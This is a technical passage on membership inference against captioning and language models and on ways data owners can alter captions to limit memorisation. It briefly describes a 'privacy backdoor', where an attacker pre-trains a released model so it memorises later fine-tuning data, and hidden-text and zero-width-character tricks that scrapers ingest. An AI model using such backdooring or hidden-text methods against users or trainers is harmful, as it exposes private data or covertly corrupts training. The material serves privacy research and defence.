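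The example is invented, but there is evidence that overall loss misses part of the signal. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, adding the Min-K score to the comparison with a reference model gave a higher AUC than the comparison alone. Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, found that the spread of an example's loss during training identifies vulnerable examples better than the loss itself, although computing it requires the training records. Aerni and colleagues adapted their attacks to five defences for image classifiers, aimed them at the most vulnerable examples, and found about ten times the leakage that earlier evaluations had reported. Liu and colleagues run Min-K and other attacks alongside exploitation, so the criterion is not their only evidence for ExpShield.

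Accepting any exploitation value at or below zero can still leave membership exposed. If the caption's rank goes from 200 to 600, exploitation is $-1.1$ and the defence passes. The text is then harder to guess, but an attacker with a comparison model can see that the caption has become unusually hard to predict and can take this as a sign that the trainer used an altered copy. To hide membership, exploitation should be close to zero.

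The difference in a caption's rank between a model trained with it and one trained without it will rarely be exactly zero, because training is random. Two models trained without the caption would also rank it differently, and about half of such comparisons would give a value above zero with no leak. A single value of 0.1 therefore means little until someone repeats the training to measure how much the rank varies by chance.

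### Leaving out the whole group

The exact definition needs a new model for every text. For 300 protected captions, that means 300 extra training runs. Liu and colleagues instead train one comparison model without any of the protected texts and use it for all of them:

$$\widehat{\text{Ex}}(x) = E_\theta(x) - E_{\theta_{\setminus D_{\text{pro}}}}(x),$$

where $D_{\text{pro}}$ is the protected part of the training set. If every text is protected, nothing remains to train on, and the comparison model is simply the model as it was before fine-tuning.

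The error comes from texts that help the model predict one another. Suppose the group contains thirty captions about Ilse. One of them ranks 20th when the trainer uses all thirty, 60th when only that caption is missing, and 200th when the whole group is missing. Its exact exploitation is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, but the shortcut gives 2.3 because it also counts what the model learned from the other twenty-nine. The higher number may be more useful to an owner who wants to know what publishing the whole album would reveal, but it overstates the exploitation of a single caption.

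Liu and colleagues say that the shortcut is more accurate when the protected share is small. Both models are trained on the unprotected texts, so any change in those texts' exposure must come from other texts or from chance. In the paper's plots, these changes reach roughly 0.5 when 5% of texts are protected. With 80% protected, they reach roughly 2, which is nearly as large as the whole effect in the worked example.

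### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy makes a promise about the training procedure, whatever the data. A randomised procedure $\mathcal{T}$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{T}(D)\in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{T}(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

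The number $\epsilon$ is the privacy budget, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Liu and colleagues state that exploitation is then at most $\epsilon$, except with probability $\delta$. They give no full proof, but a short argument covers the case $\delta=0$. Any other candidate $x'$ has some chance of getting a loss no higher than that of $x$ from the trained model. Removing $x$ from the training data can multiply this chance by at most $e^\epsilon$. Summed over all candidates, this means that the average rank of $x$ without training on it is at most $e^\epsilon$ times its average rank with training. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, training on $x$ can improve an average rank of 200 only to about 181.

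The bound requires averaging over training runs. A procedure that did not use its data and produced random weights would have $\epsilon=0$, yet two separate runs would rank the caption differently, and comparing them in one of the two possible orders would give a positive exploitation.

Measured exploitation can give a lower bound on the privacy budget but not an upper bound. If exploitation, computed from average ranks, is 2.3, then a procedure with $\delta=0$ cannot have a budget below 2.3. A measured value of 0.1 rules out only budgets below 0.1, and the true budget may be very large or may not exist. A low value for one text, one training set and one score does not establish the guarantee, which must cover every example, training set and attack. "Name and shame", for example, would give zero exploitation for every text but one. ExpShield changes the text but not the training procedure,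 so it provides no such guarantee, however low its measured exploitation.

### Which pairs CLIP memorises

Exploitation depends on a caption's loss, which a matching model does not compute. The with-and-without measure that Wang and colleagues use for CLIP, called CLIPMem, relies on similarity instead. It starts from a score for how well a model $f$ aligns an image $I$ with its caption $c$:

$$A_f(I,c) = s_f(I,c) - \operatorname{mean}_{c'}\, s_f(I,c') - \operatorname{mean}_{I'}\, s_f(I',c),$$

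where $s_f$ is the cosine similarity under $f$, and $c'$ and $I'$ run over captions and images that neither model trained on. If training uses altered copies of the pair, such as cropped images, the first term is an average over those copies. The last two terms are there because contrastive training also pushes a pair away from everything else. With $g$ trained without the pair,

$$\text{CLIPMem}(I,c) = A_f(I,c) - A_g(I,c).$$

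If the pair's own similarity is 0.45 under $f$ and 0.30 under $g$, and the two averages are each 0.10 under $f$ and 0.12 under $g$, the score is $(0.45 - 0.10 - 0.10) - (0.30 - 0.12 - 0.12) = 0.25 - 0.06 = 0.19$. Wang and colleagues also leave out a whole group of pairs at once (5,000 in their main experiment), but they train $g$ on a different group in its place, so the training set doesn't shrink as it does in Liu and colleagues' shortcut.

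Wang and colleagues shuffled captions at random to make wrongly captioned pairs, which had an average score of 0.586, against 0.440 for the correct ones. They calculated each score by dividing the raw difference in similarity by the range of those differences in the dataset. The scores are a fair way to compare the two groups within one model, but comparing models is riskier because the scores would stay the same if every raw difference became ten times smaller. The average was 0.425 for a model that saw 7 million web pairs once each, close to the 0.438 for 100 passes over about 70,000 pairs. These similar averages therefore do not contradict Gomez's finding that the leak shrinks as the training set grows.

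Wang and colleagues describe the web captions that CLIP memorised most as imprecise or incorrect. These captions include "At Hellfest with After Forever", the name of an arts centre with its city and a date, and an email signature from a phone. Several are accurate but contain details that nobody could work out from the picture. The most vulnerable CIFAR-10 pictures in Aerni and colleagues' experiment were similar in this respect. They included people labelled "truck", a bird on a car, and an aeroplane without wings.

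For an owner choosing what to protect, this gives "Ilse by the lake, the summer before she moved" priority over "elderly woman beside lake". It appears to conflict with Liu and colleagues' result that already predictable texts gain the most, but that result comes partly from the logarithmic scale and concerns a different training loss. Wang and colleagues found similar results on BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2, but CLIPMem measures only the match between image and caption there, not how well the model can write the caption. Ordinary captions are not safe either. Correctly captioned pairs scored 0.44 on average, three-quarters of the average for shuffled pairs, and some scored well above that.

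## Memorisation triggers in texts and captions

An owner who wants to protect the caption "Ilse by the lake, the summer before she moved" still has to choose which words to alter. Liu and colleagues base the choice on their memorisation trigger hypothesis, which is that a model memorises a text mainly by retaining its hard-to-predict tokens. To find these tokens, the memorisation triggers, the owner runs the text through an open language model (the proxy model) and marks the $K$ tokens to which it gives the lowest probability in context. In their tests of the hypothesis, Liu and colleagues set $K$ to 40% of the text's length. Every text has triggers, even "dog on the beach", because tokens are ranked against others in the same text and not against a fixed threshold.

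The hypothesis may mean only that hard tokens hold most of the trace that training leaves, in which case altering "Ilse" hides the name and little else. The word "trigger" suggests that hard tokens also make the model memorise the easy words around them. If so, altering one word could protect the whole caption.

A memorisation trigger is an ordinary word that was already in the training text. It differs from a backdoor trigger in security research, which is a pattern that an attacker plants in training data so that the finished model misbehaves whenever an input contains it. Liu and colleagues also test their defence against a "privacy backdoor", which, despite its name, involves no trigger phrase. The attacker trains the starting model for two extra passes on similar data before releasing it, so that it memorises more of the data that a trainer later fine-tunes it on.

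Some triggers are added deliberately. Liu and colleagues hide "artificial triggers" in a text, improbable tokens meant to draw the model's learning away from the original words. MMGuard, a separate defence for image-text data, also uses text triggers. A model can memorise added tokens so well that they work as a watermark. Liu and colleagues hid five kinds of string in medical conversations and could detect all five by testing a model for the exact strings. An owner who can no longer detect the original wording could therefore test for the hidden string.

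### Why hard tokens should leave a mark

The argument for the hypothesis has three premises:

1. Training pushes hardest on the tokens that the model predicts badly.
2. Different models find the same tokens hard, so an owner's proxy can identify the triggers for a model the owner has never seen.
3. Removing those tokens from the training text removes most of what an attack detects.

The first premise follows from the loss. A language model gives every possible next token $j$ a score $z_j$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_j = e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. If $c$ is the correct token, the loss is $-\log p_c$, and its gradient with respect to the correct token's score is

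$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_c)}{\partial z_c} = -(1-p_c).$$

The push on that score therefore has size $1-p_c$, which is 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01 and 0.1 for one with probability 0.9. The difference is even larger for the log-probability, which most attacks use. If the remaining probability is spread thinly over many other tokens, a small step along the gradient raises $\log p_c$ roughly in proportion to $(1-p_c)^2$, which is 0.98 for the first token and 0.01 for the second. This calculation assumes that training can adjust each score separately, but training actually adjusts weights that all tokens share.

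The push also levels off as a token's probability approaches zero. A token with probability 0.0001 gets a push of 0.9999, barely more than the 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01, and a token with probability 0.5 still gets half the maximum. So the formula separates hard words from easy ones, but gives little reason to treat the hardest word in a caption differently from the next few.

A larger increase in a word's probability does not by itself show memorisation, because the model may learn the same thing from other texts. Liu and colleagues trained BLIP-2 on IAPR TC-12, a collection whose captions come with a location and a date. After training on a few thousand of them, a model may well assign a high probability to a place name and a month near the end of any such caption. "August" then becomes more probable even in captions the model has never seen, so the increase does not help an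 attacker identify which captions were in the training data.

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of predicting text from left to right. It measured how far each token's loss fell during fine-tuning and found that the tokens with the largest falls were often poor signs of membership, because their loss also fell for non-members. Smaller but consistent falls on words specific to one text were more informative.

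Some hard tokens barely improve. *JUMP* (2026), an attack on the same kind of model, selects tokens to which a reference model gives low confidence. For 23.7% of 256,000 selected tokens, the target and reference models' scores differed by less than 0.05. Members still improved more than non-members on average in all six text collections. Hardness therefore helps locate the signal but does not guarantee that any particular token carries it. It is uncertain how far these results apply to BLIP-2, whose language model works from left to right.

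For the second premise, Liu and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of six models from three families (GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM) and found that the models agreed on which tokens were hard to predict. They show this agreement in a plot but report no measure of overlap. They therefore use GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as the proxy in all their experiments, including those on BLIP-2. But all six models take only text as input, so their agreement is good evidence for an owner defending a news article but little evidence about a model that also takes images.

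### Deleting the triggers

To test the third premise, Liu and colleagues deleted the hardest 40% of tokens from the training texts and, for comparison, a random 40%. They then attacked the models trained on each version, using the loss and Min-K.

| Training text | AUC of the loss attack | AUC of Min-K |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Without the hardest 40% of tokens | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Without a random 40% of tokens | 0.62 | 0.68 |

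Deleting hard tokens works better than deleting random ones, but random deletion is surprisingly effective. Against the loss attack, deleting the hardest 40% of tokens lowers the AUC by 0.22, and deleting a random 40% lowers it by 0.17, more than three-quarters as much. A likely reason is that any deletion also changes the context of the remaining words, so the model no longer learns to predict them after the words that originally preceded them.

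Liu and colleagues emphasise the Min-K result, where the gap between random and targeted deletion is 0.12. That comparison is nearly circular, because Min-K scores a text's least probable tokens, which are mostly the ones the experimenters deleted, and a model can hardly memorise words missing from its training text. The loss attack is the fairer test since it uses every token, and it shows a gap of only 0.05. Even this gap partly reflects the deleted tokens, because improbable tokens account for most of a text's total loss.

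The deletion test supports the claim that hard tokens hold much of the trace, but it doesn't show that they make the model memorise neighbouring tokens. Testing that would require training on the complete texts and, separately, on the texts without the triggers, then comparing scores on only the easy 60% of each text.

Liu and colleagues took a version of GPT-2 with the privacy backdoor and fine-tuned it on medical conversations. They disturbed the protected texts in two ways: by hiding random tokens between words, and by inserting invisible characters that break words into unusual tokens. To compare placements, they tried each method at random places and at the triggers, always adding 40% of the text's length.

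| Attack | Random tokens, random places | Random tokens, before triggers | Invisible characters, random places | Invisible characters, inside triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss against a reference model | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.648 | 0.566 |
| Loss | 0.674 | 0.671 | 0.648 | 0.587 |
| Min-K | 0.679 | 0.644 | 0.614 | 0.503 |
| Compression-normalised loss | 0.658 | 0.657 | 0.624 | 0.562 |

Putting random tokens before the triggers makes almost no difference except to Min-K. With invisible characters, targeting the triggers lowers the AUC by 0.06 to 0.11. This pattern fits the weaker claim. A random token before "Ilse" leaves the name for the model to learn, whereas an invisible character inside it removes the name's usual tokens from the training text, much as deletion would. If disturbing a trigger also protected the words around it, putting random tokens before the triggers should have helped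 more.

The comparison is small, however. All the true positive rates Liu and colleagues report for it are multiples of 1/33, which suggests it used only a few dozen protected texts. With 33 members, the standard error of an AUC at chance is at least 0.05, however many non-members there are. The four attacks agree on the direction, but they use the same probabilities from the same model, so they aren't four independent tests.

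*Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), a study of how language models memorise during training, provides some support for the stronger claim. It found that a unique identifier helps a model memorise a text, and noted that numerals and proper nouns can serve as near-unique identifiers in ordinary writing. The models also memorised nouns, proper nouns and numerals faster than verbs and adjectives. It is plausible that "Ilse" works like an artificial identifier and helps the model recall the lake and the summer, but the faster learning of names doesn't by itself show this.

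### Attacks that read only the hard tokens

If hard tokens hold most of the trace, an attacker should do better by ignoring the rest. Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026), in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, tested this on fine-tuned text-only models. Their attack, HT-MIA, works as follows:

1. It computes the probability of every token under the target model and under a reference model, usually the same model before fine-tuning.
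2. It keeps the tokens with the lowest probabilities under the target model.
3. Its score is the share of those tokens to which the target model gives a higher probability than the reference model does.

If eight of ten hard tokens have become more probable, for example, the score is 0.8. Jawad and colleagues split each dataset at random into members and non-members, and compared HT-MIA with seven older attacks. The most informative comparison is with Ratio, which also uses a reference model but scores the whole text. On synthetic clinical notes and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, HT-MIA had an AUC of 0.735 and Ratio 0.675. At a 1% false positive rate, HT-MIA identified 8.2% of members and Ratio 2.7%. On Wikipedia articles, HT-MIA led by 0.047 or 0.073 AUC, depending on the model. On a second collection of clinical notes, its lead on the same Llama model was only 0.002.

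Ratio scored about three points higher than HT-MIA on film reviews, and Jawad and colleagues suggest that this is because the reviews are short and formulaic. Captions are even shorter and often just as formulaic, so the advantage of using only hard tokens may not carry over to them. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of selecting hard tokens, because HT-MIA counts improvements instead of adding up their sizes. Counting alone could prevent a few tokens with very large changes from dominating the score.

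Estimating hardness without a reference model was less useful. Min-K++, which refines Min-K by accounting for the probabilities of alternative tokens, did worse than the plain loss in five of six comparisons on the clinical notes.

### What the picture gives away

Because a captioning model also has the picture, a word can be hard for GPT-2 and easy for the model that eventually trains on it. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) offers a measured example. It used surprisal, minus the logarithm of a word's probability, from a captioning model called PaliGemma and from a text-only version fine-tuned on the same captions. For the caption "A polar bear is swimming", these were the values:

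| | A | polar | bear | is | swimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the picture | 10.34 | 7.87 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 2.95 |
| With the picture | 10.45 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 1.43 | 0.39 |

At a 40% cutoff, two of the five words are triggers. They are "A" and "polar" without the picture, and "A" and "is" with it. "A" is hard to predict either way, presumably because no word precedes it, and it would be an odd word to protect. A text-only proxy would select "polar", which is easy to predict with the picture.

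A caption can contain details that its photograph does not show. One invented example, in the style of IAPR TC-12, is "a tourist in a red jacket beside two llamas, Laguna Colorada, August 2004". The table below gives illustrative probabilities for its words under a text-only model and a captioning model that has not trained on this pair, counting each word as one token. The last column gives the size of the gradient, $1-p$, when the picture is present. The table omits "a" and "in" on the assumption that both models predict them easily.

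| Word | Probability from text alone | Probability with the picture | Gradient with the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| tourist | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| red | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| jacket | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| beside | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| two | 0.015 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| llamas | 0.0005 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Laguna | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| Colorada | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| August | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
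| 2004 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The caption has 13 words, so a 40% cut selects five. The text-only model selects "llamas", "Laguna", "tourist", "August" and "two". The captioning model would select "Laguna", "August", "2004", "Colorada" and "tourist". Three words are on both lists, but the text-only model also selects "llamas" and "two", which describe what anyone can see and count, and misses the year and half of the place name. The difference matters more when the owner can alter very little. An owner who could alter only one word would, using the text-only model, change "llamas" and leave "Laguna" as it was.

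Real captions partly support this sorting. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* covered more than 200,000 image-caption pairs in 30 languages. The picture usually made surprisal more even within a caption. Where it made surprisal less even, the main cause was proper nouns, numerals and adjectives, whose surprisal typically rose. The sorting of place names and years fits that finding well. The sorting of "red" and "two" fits less well, since one is an adjective and the other a numeral, and captioning models often recognise an object better than its attributes. The table's probabilities for these two words may be too high.

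When a picture only makes words easier to predict, GPT-2's mistakes are mostly false alarms, which lead the owner to apply some protection unnecessarily. A worse mistake is possible when the caption contradicts the picture, because a text-only proxy cannot detect the resulting trigger. If somebody captions a photograph of a cat "dog on the beach", "dog" is an ordinary word given the text alone but a very unlikely one given the image. Wang and colleagues found that CLIP memorised wrongly captioned pairs more than correctly captioned ones. CLIP trains on a different loss, but the gradient argument suggests the same pattern for captioning models.

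An owner who has the picture could avoid both kinds of mistake by using an open captioning model as the proxy. GPT-2 would still be the better proxy if the trainer discarded the pictures and used only the captions, as plain text.

### An attack that disturbs the picture

Zheng, Zhang and Wan (2025), in *Tracing Training Footprints*, built an attack on the idea that a word's difficulty depends on the picture. One of their examples is a description of two wheelbarrows used as planters. A text-only measure overrates the difficulty of "wheelbarrows", since the picture shows them. Their attack, PC-MMIA, adds a little random noise $\epsilon$ to the image embeddings (the numbers that represent the picture) and then subtracts the same noise instead. For each token $y_i$ of the text it measures the average fall in log-probability,

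$$\delta_i = \log p(y_i \mid I) - \tfrac12\big[\log p(y_i \mid I+\epsilon) + \log p(y_i \mid I-\epsilon)\big],$$

where every probability also depends on the earlier tokens and the instruction. The attack turns these falls into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the original log-probabilities:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\delta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\delta_j}}, \qquad S = \sum_i w_i \log p(y_i \mid I).$$

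A higher $S$ suggests a member. The noise is too weak to change what the picture shows, so Zheng and colleagues argue that a prediction based on general knowledge should stay the same, while one memorised from this particular picture should be more likely to change.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model trained on the llama photograph gives "Laguna" a probability of 0.4 with the exact picture and 0.1 with either noisy version, so $\delta$ is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If the probability of "jacket" falls only from 0.8 to 0.75, its $\delta$ is about 0.06, and "Laguna" gets nearly four times the weight of "jacket". If $\delta$ differed by only 0.1 between the two words, their weights would differ by about 10%, and $S$ would stay close to the negative of the plain loss.

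Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM. They divided three collections of images and texts at random and mixed the member part of each into the models' original fine-tuning data, so the test avoids the problem of members and non-members from different sources. These are the AUCs:

| Model and collection | Loss | Min-K | PC-MMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, NoCaps | 0.671 | 0.700 | 0.735 |
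| LLaVA, Flickr30K | 0.651 | 0.683 | 0.703 |
| LLaVA, PixMo | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.754 |
| CogVLM, NoCaps | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.741 |
| CogVLM, Flickr30K | 0.681 | 0.716 | 0.717 |
| CogVLM, PixMo | 0.725 | 0.728 | 0.781 |

Min-K beats the loss in all six rows, by 0.002 to 0.035. It uses the tokens that are hardest to predict with the image present, so this result modestly supports the trigger hypothesis in vision-language models, provided the image affects which tokens are hard.

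PC-MMIA beats Min-K by 0.05 to 0.06 on PixMo, whose texts vary widely in length. On the two caption collections its lead is at most 0.035, and with CogVLM it is only 0.007 and 0.001. With 2,500 members and 2,500 non-members, the standard error at chance would be about 0.008, so the two CogVLM gains could be luck. Min-K++ narrowly beat PC-MMIA on Flickr30K with LLaVA, at 0.707, but it requires the probabilities of all possible next tokens, while PC-MMIA requires only those of the tokens that actually appear.

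The weights help, since the AUC for LLaVA fell to between 0.668 and 0.683 when Zheng and colleagues used the raw values of $\delta$ as weights, without the softmax step. Both adding and subtracting the noise, rather than doing only one, mattered much less. Noise in one direction gave nearly the same results and was sometimes slightly better.

The implications for triggers are less clear than the AUCs, because a large $\delta$ has two possible causes. The model may have memorised that this exact picture goes with "Laguna", or the word may depend on something visible, as "llamas" does, so that its probability drops when the picture becomes noisy, whether or not the model has trained on the pair. If the cause is memorisation, the important tokens are still hard ones, which the model has learned to predict from the picture. If the cause is visual dependence, the attack gains from giving weight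 to words that were never hard to predict from the picture. Comparing the weights of words like "Laguna" and "llamas" in members and non-members would help to distinguish the two causes.

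## Altering one caption before release

The owner of "a tourist in a red jacket beside two llamas, Laguna Colorada, August 2004" wants to publish the caption so that people can read it normally but a model trained on it learns little about the original wording. Liu and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem. Let $x$ be the original text, $\delta$ the alteration, $x_\delta$ the published text and $D_{\setminus x}$ the rest of the training data. The owner looks for

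$$\min_{\delta}\ \text{Adv}(x;\theta_\delta,\mathcal{A})$$

subject to

$$\theta_\delta\in\arg\min_\theta L(D_{\setminus x}\cup\{x_\delta\};\theta),$$

$$\text{chars}(x)\subseteq\text{chars}(x_\delta),\qquad \frac{\text{EditDist}(x,x_\delta)}{|x|}\le b.$$

The defender alters the caption to minimise the advantage of an attack $\mathcal{A}$ that tests the original caption on $\theta_\delta$, a model trained in the ordinary way on the altered caption. The altered caption must contain every character of the original at least as many times as the original does, and the number of edits can be at most a fraction $b$ of the original's length.

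The condition on characters is looser than the aim behind it. It ignores order, so the owner could replace "llamas" with its anagram "small a", and it doesn't require the additions to be invisible. Liu and colleagues' methods are stricter than their formula, because they keep the original characters in order and hide everything they add.

*TextCloak* (2026), a method for making text unlearnable, also has the data owner choose alterations by their effect on a model trained on the altered text. The owner chooses those that maximise the model's error on held-out data, whereas in ExpShield any increase in that error is a side effect.

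### Two substitutes for the full problem

To solve the problem directly, the owner would have to train a model for every candidate alteration and then attack each model. Even an owner with unlimited computing power couldn't do this, because the rest of the data, the training procedure and the attack are all unknown. Aiming for low exploitation, or for a high loss on $x$ after training, removes the need to know the attack, but the owner would still need to know the other data and the training procedure. Liu and colleagues call the owner's position "zero-knowledge" in their conference slides.

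One alternative is to use an open proxy model in place of the future model and look for additions that give the altered text a high loss under the proxy. This changes the problem, because the owner wants the *original* text to remain hard to predict *after* training, while the proxy measures how hard the *altered* text is to predict *before* training. Liu and colleagues connect the two by arguing that training will concentrate on the strange additions and neglect the words around them. That is plausible, since training adjusts most for improbable tokens, but the calculation doesn't guarantee it.

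Synthetic noise can replace optimised noise and takes less computation to produce. Earlier work on images had found that simple synthetic patches could replace optimised ones. Liu and colleagues mostly use synthetic noise, and optimise only when the budget is very small.

### Six ways to alter the llama caption

If each word counts as one token, a budget of 0.4 allows five hidden tokens in the 13-word caption. With the illustrative probabilities used earlier, a text-only proxy selects "tourist", "two", "llamas", "Laguna" and "August" as the memorisation triggers. In the table, the hidden words, which are invented, are in italics, and a dot marks a zero-width space.

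| Variant | Text in the page's source |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced insertion (UDP) | a tourist *gravel* in a *seven* red jacket *oddly* beside two *tax* llamas, Laguna *fern* Colorada, August 2004 |
| Random insertion (UNP) | a *gravel* tourist in *seven* a *oddly* red jacket beside two llamas, *tax* Laguna Colorada, August *fern* 2004 |
| Targeted insertion (TP) | a *gravel* tourist in a red jacket beside *seven* two *oddly* llamas, *tax* Laguna Colorada, *fern* August 2004 |
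| Low-probability filler (TP-P) | a *whereupon* tourist in a red jacket beside *ngth* two *hereby* llamas, *ovich* Laguna Colorada, *mph* August 2004 |
| Optimised filler (TP-OP) | a *museum* tourist in a red jacket beside *exactly* two *alpaca* llamas, *Bolivia* Laguna Colorada, *early* August 2004 |
| Word splitting (TP-OOV) | a tour·ist in a red jacket beside t·wo lla·mas, La·guna Colorada, Aug·ust 2004 |

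Evenly spaced, random and targeted insertion all choose filler at random from a vocabulary and differ only in where they insert it. Low-probability filler uses the same positions as targeted insertion, but inserts the token to which the proxy assigns the lowest probability given the preceding text. The inserted token serves as an artificial trigger, which Liu and colleagues call a pitfall.

The least likely token for GPT-2 may not be especially unlikely for another model. Liu and colleagues found that the choice of where to put filler carried over to other models better than the choice of filler itself. Low-probability filler may also be repetitive, because the least likely tokens are probably often the same few that GPT-2 rarely saw in training. The owner also publishes text rather than tokens, so a trainer with a different tokenizer will split the filler differently. This matters little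 for random words but can undo a careful choice of unlikely tokens.

### Searching for the best filler

Optimised filler takes account of the trigger after each slot as well as the text before it. Let $S$ be the set of slots, and let $\ell_i$ be the proxy's loss on the token at position $i$ of the altered text, given everything before it. The search minimises

$$L_P=\beta_1\operatorname*{mean}_{i\in S}\ \ell_i+\beta_2\operatorname*{mean}_{i\in S}\ \ell_{i+1}.$$

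Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on the filler and $\ell_{i+1}$ the loss on the trigger that follows it. A coefficient of 1 favours filler that makes the corresponding token easy to predict, $-1$ favours filler that makes it hard to predict, and 0 leaves out that token's loss. Liu and colleagues set both coefficients to $-1$ by default. The example in the table instead assumes $\beta_1=0$ and $\beta_2=1$, so "alpaca" is chosen to make "llamas" easier to predict. A real search would probably produce filler that looks less sensible.

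The search uses greedy coordinate gradient, a method that researchers first developed to find strings that make chatbots break their rules:

1. Fill every slot with a random token.
2. For each slot, compute the gradient of $L_P$ with respect to the filler's embedding (the vector that represents the token inside the model). Use it to list the $k$ replacements that look most likely to lower $L_P$.
3. Make a batch of copies of the text. In each copy, choose one slot at random and replace its filler with a random token from that slot's list.
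4. Compute $L_P$ for every copy and keep the copy with the lowest value.
5. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

The gradient predicts the effect of swapping one token for another only roughly, so step 4 checks the actual values.

Liu and colleagues compared settings of the two coefficients on GPT-2, fine-tuned on medical conversations. The budget was 0.01, or about ten hidden tokens in a full passage of 1,024. These are the AUCs of the best of four attacks:

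| Filler | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.888 |
| Random tokens in random places | | | 0.881 |
| Easy filler | 1 | 0 | 0.837 |
| Easy trigger | 0 | 1 | 0.782 |
| Easy filler, easy trigger | 1 | 1 | 0.788 |
| Hard filler, easy trigger | −1 | 1 | 0.784 |
| Hard filler, hard trigger | −1 | −1 | 0.788 |

Ten random tokens barely change the AUC, but ten optimised ones lower it by about 0.1. Liu and colleagues say $\beta_2=1$ works because the model learns to predict the trigger from the filler, which is missing from the attacker's clean copy. Another possible explanation is that the filler makes the gradient smaller. If "alpaca" raises the probability of "llamas" from 0.0005 to 0.5, the gradient on the score for "llamas" halves, so training on that word should change the model less.

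Making the trigger *harder* to predict works just as well, which weakens both explanations. The four settings that take the trigger into account are within 0.006 of one another, whether they make it easier or harder to predict. The test again seems to have used only a few dozen passages, so differences this small are not meaningful. Even the gap between 0.837 and the rest could be partly due to chance. The ablation supports searching for filler, but gives no reason to prefer the default coefficients.

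Whether the optimised filler can match random insertion on a smaller budget depends on the attack. In an earlier version of their paper, Liu and colleagues report that the optimised filler reduced the plain loss attack's AUC to 0.676 with a budget of 0.01, while random insertion needed a budget of 0.4 to reach 0.677. Against the attack with a reference model, however, the AUC at those budgets was 0.788 with the optimised filler and 0.695 with random insertion.

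Captions gain little from such a small budget because they are short. The llama caption has 13 tokens, so a 1% budget rounds down to zero hidden tokens. Even one hidden token requires a budget of at least 1/13, or about 0.077.

### One character inside a word

Word splitting inserts a randomly chosen invisible character at a random place inside each trigger. Liu and colleagues give the example of "language", which is a single token (16129) in GPT-2's vocabulary. With a zero-width space after "lang", it becomes four tokens: 17204 for "lang", 9525 for the invisible character, 84 for "u" and 496 for "age". A reader sees the same word, but token 16129 has disappeared from the training text. The term "OOV", short for "out of vocabulary", is loose, since GPT-2's vocabulary contains all four tokens and only their sequence is unusual.

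Other tokenizers may treat the same character differently. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how tokenizer choice affects language models, groups tokenizers into those that keep a zero-width character as three bytes, those that give it its own token, and those that normalise or remove it. If the tokenizer removes the character, "language" is no longer split and the protection is lost. Removal may be uncommon, since *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) found that the ten tokenizers it examined consistently preserved invisible characters. About 22% of those characters added exactly one token.

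Liu and colleagues report that splits designed with GPT-2's tokenizer also work on other models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the OPT models, including the one inside the BLIP-2 they tested, also use GPT-2's tokenizer. Llama 2 is the only model in their main tests with a different one.

A random split can also fail, because a rare name such as "Colorada" probably consists of several tokens already, and an invisible character placed exactly between two of them leaves both intact. An owner could avoid this by running the tokenizer on each possible split. Liu and colleagues' extended version, TP-OOV++, uses the search loop above with invisible characters as the only candidates.

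It is also unclear what the budget means for word splitting. Five invisible characters add 7% to the llama caption's 73 characters. If the budget is measured in characters, 0.4 allows 29 invisible characters, more than the 23 gaps between letters in all five triggers. If it is measured in changed tokens, the single split in "language" uses up several edits. Liu and colleagues describe testing word splitting on captions at a budget of 0.01, which suggests that they counted characters or rounded up. Comparisons between word splitting and inserted words "at the same budget" are therefore only approximate.

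### Where the additions can hide

Hiding whole words requires page styling. The owner can put them in an element that the browser doesn't display, or give them a font size of zero and a position thousands of pixels off the screen. Liu and colleagues' demonstration page looks normal, but four common scraping tools extract the hidden words along with the visible text. A screen reader may also read off-screen text aloud, as in "two oddly llamas", unless the owner marks the element as hidden from screen readers.

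Word splitting needs no styling, because characters such as the zero-width space, non-joiner and joiner have no width of their own. Since they are also part of the text itself, Liu and colleagues recommend them for platforms where users can post text but can't control the page's code. They report that screen reading, text selection and browser search still work when every word contains such a character, and that translation works for most words. Thai and Khmer, however, use the zero-width space to mark where a line may break, so Liu and colleagues recommend styling for those scripts. In Persian, a non-joiner inside a word can visibly separate letters that should connect.

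They don't discuss the other places where a photograph's text may be stored, but the formats themselves settle most of the question.

| Where the text is | Hidden words with styling | Invisible characters |
|---|---|---|
| Visible caption on the owner's site | Yes | Yes |
| Visible caption on a photo-sharing platform | Usually not | Yes, unless the platform removes them |
| Alt text | No | Yes |
| Description stored in the image file | No | Only if the field accepts Unicode |
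| Date field in the image file | No | No, because they break the format |

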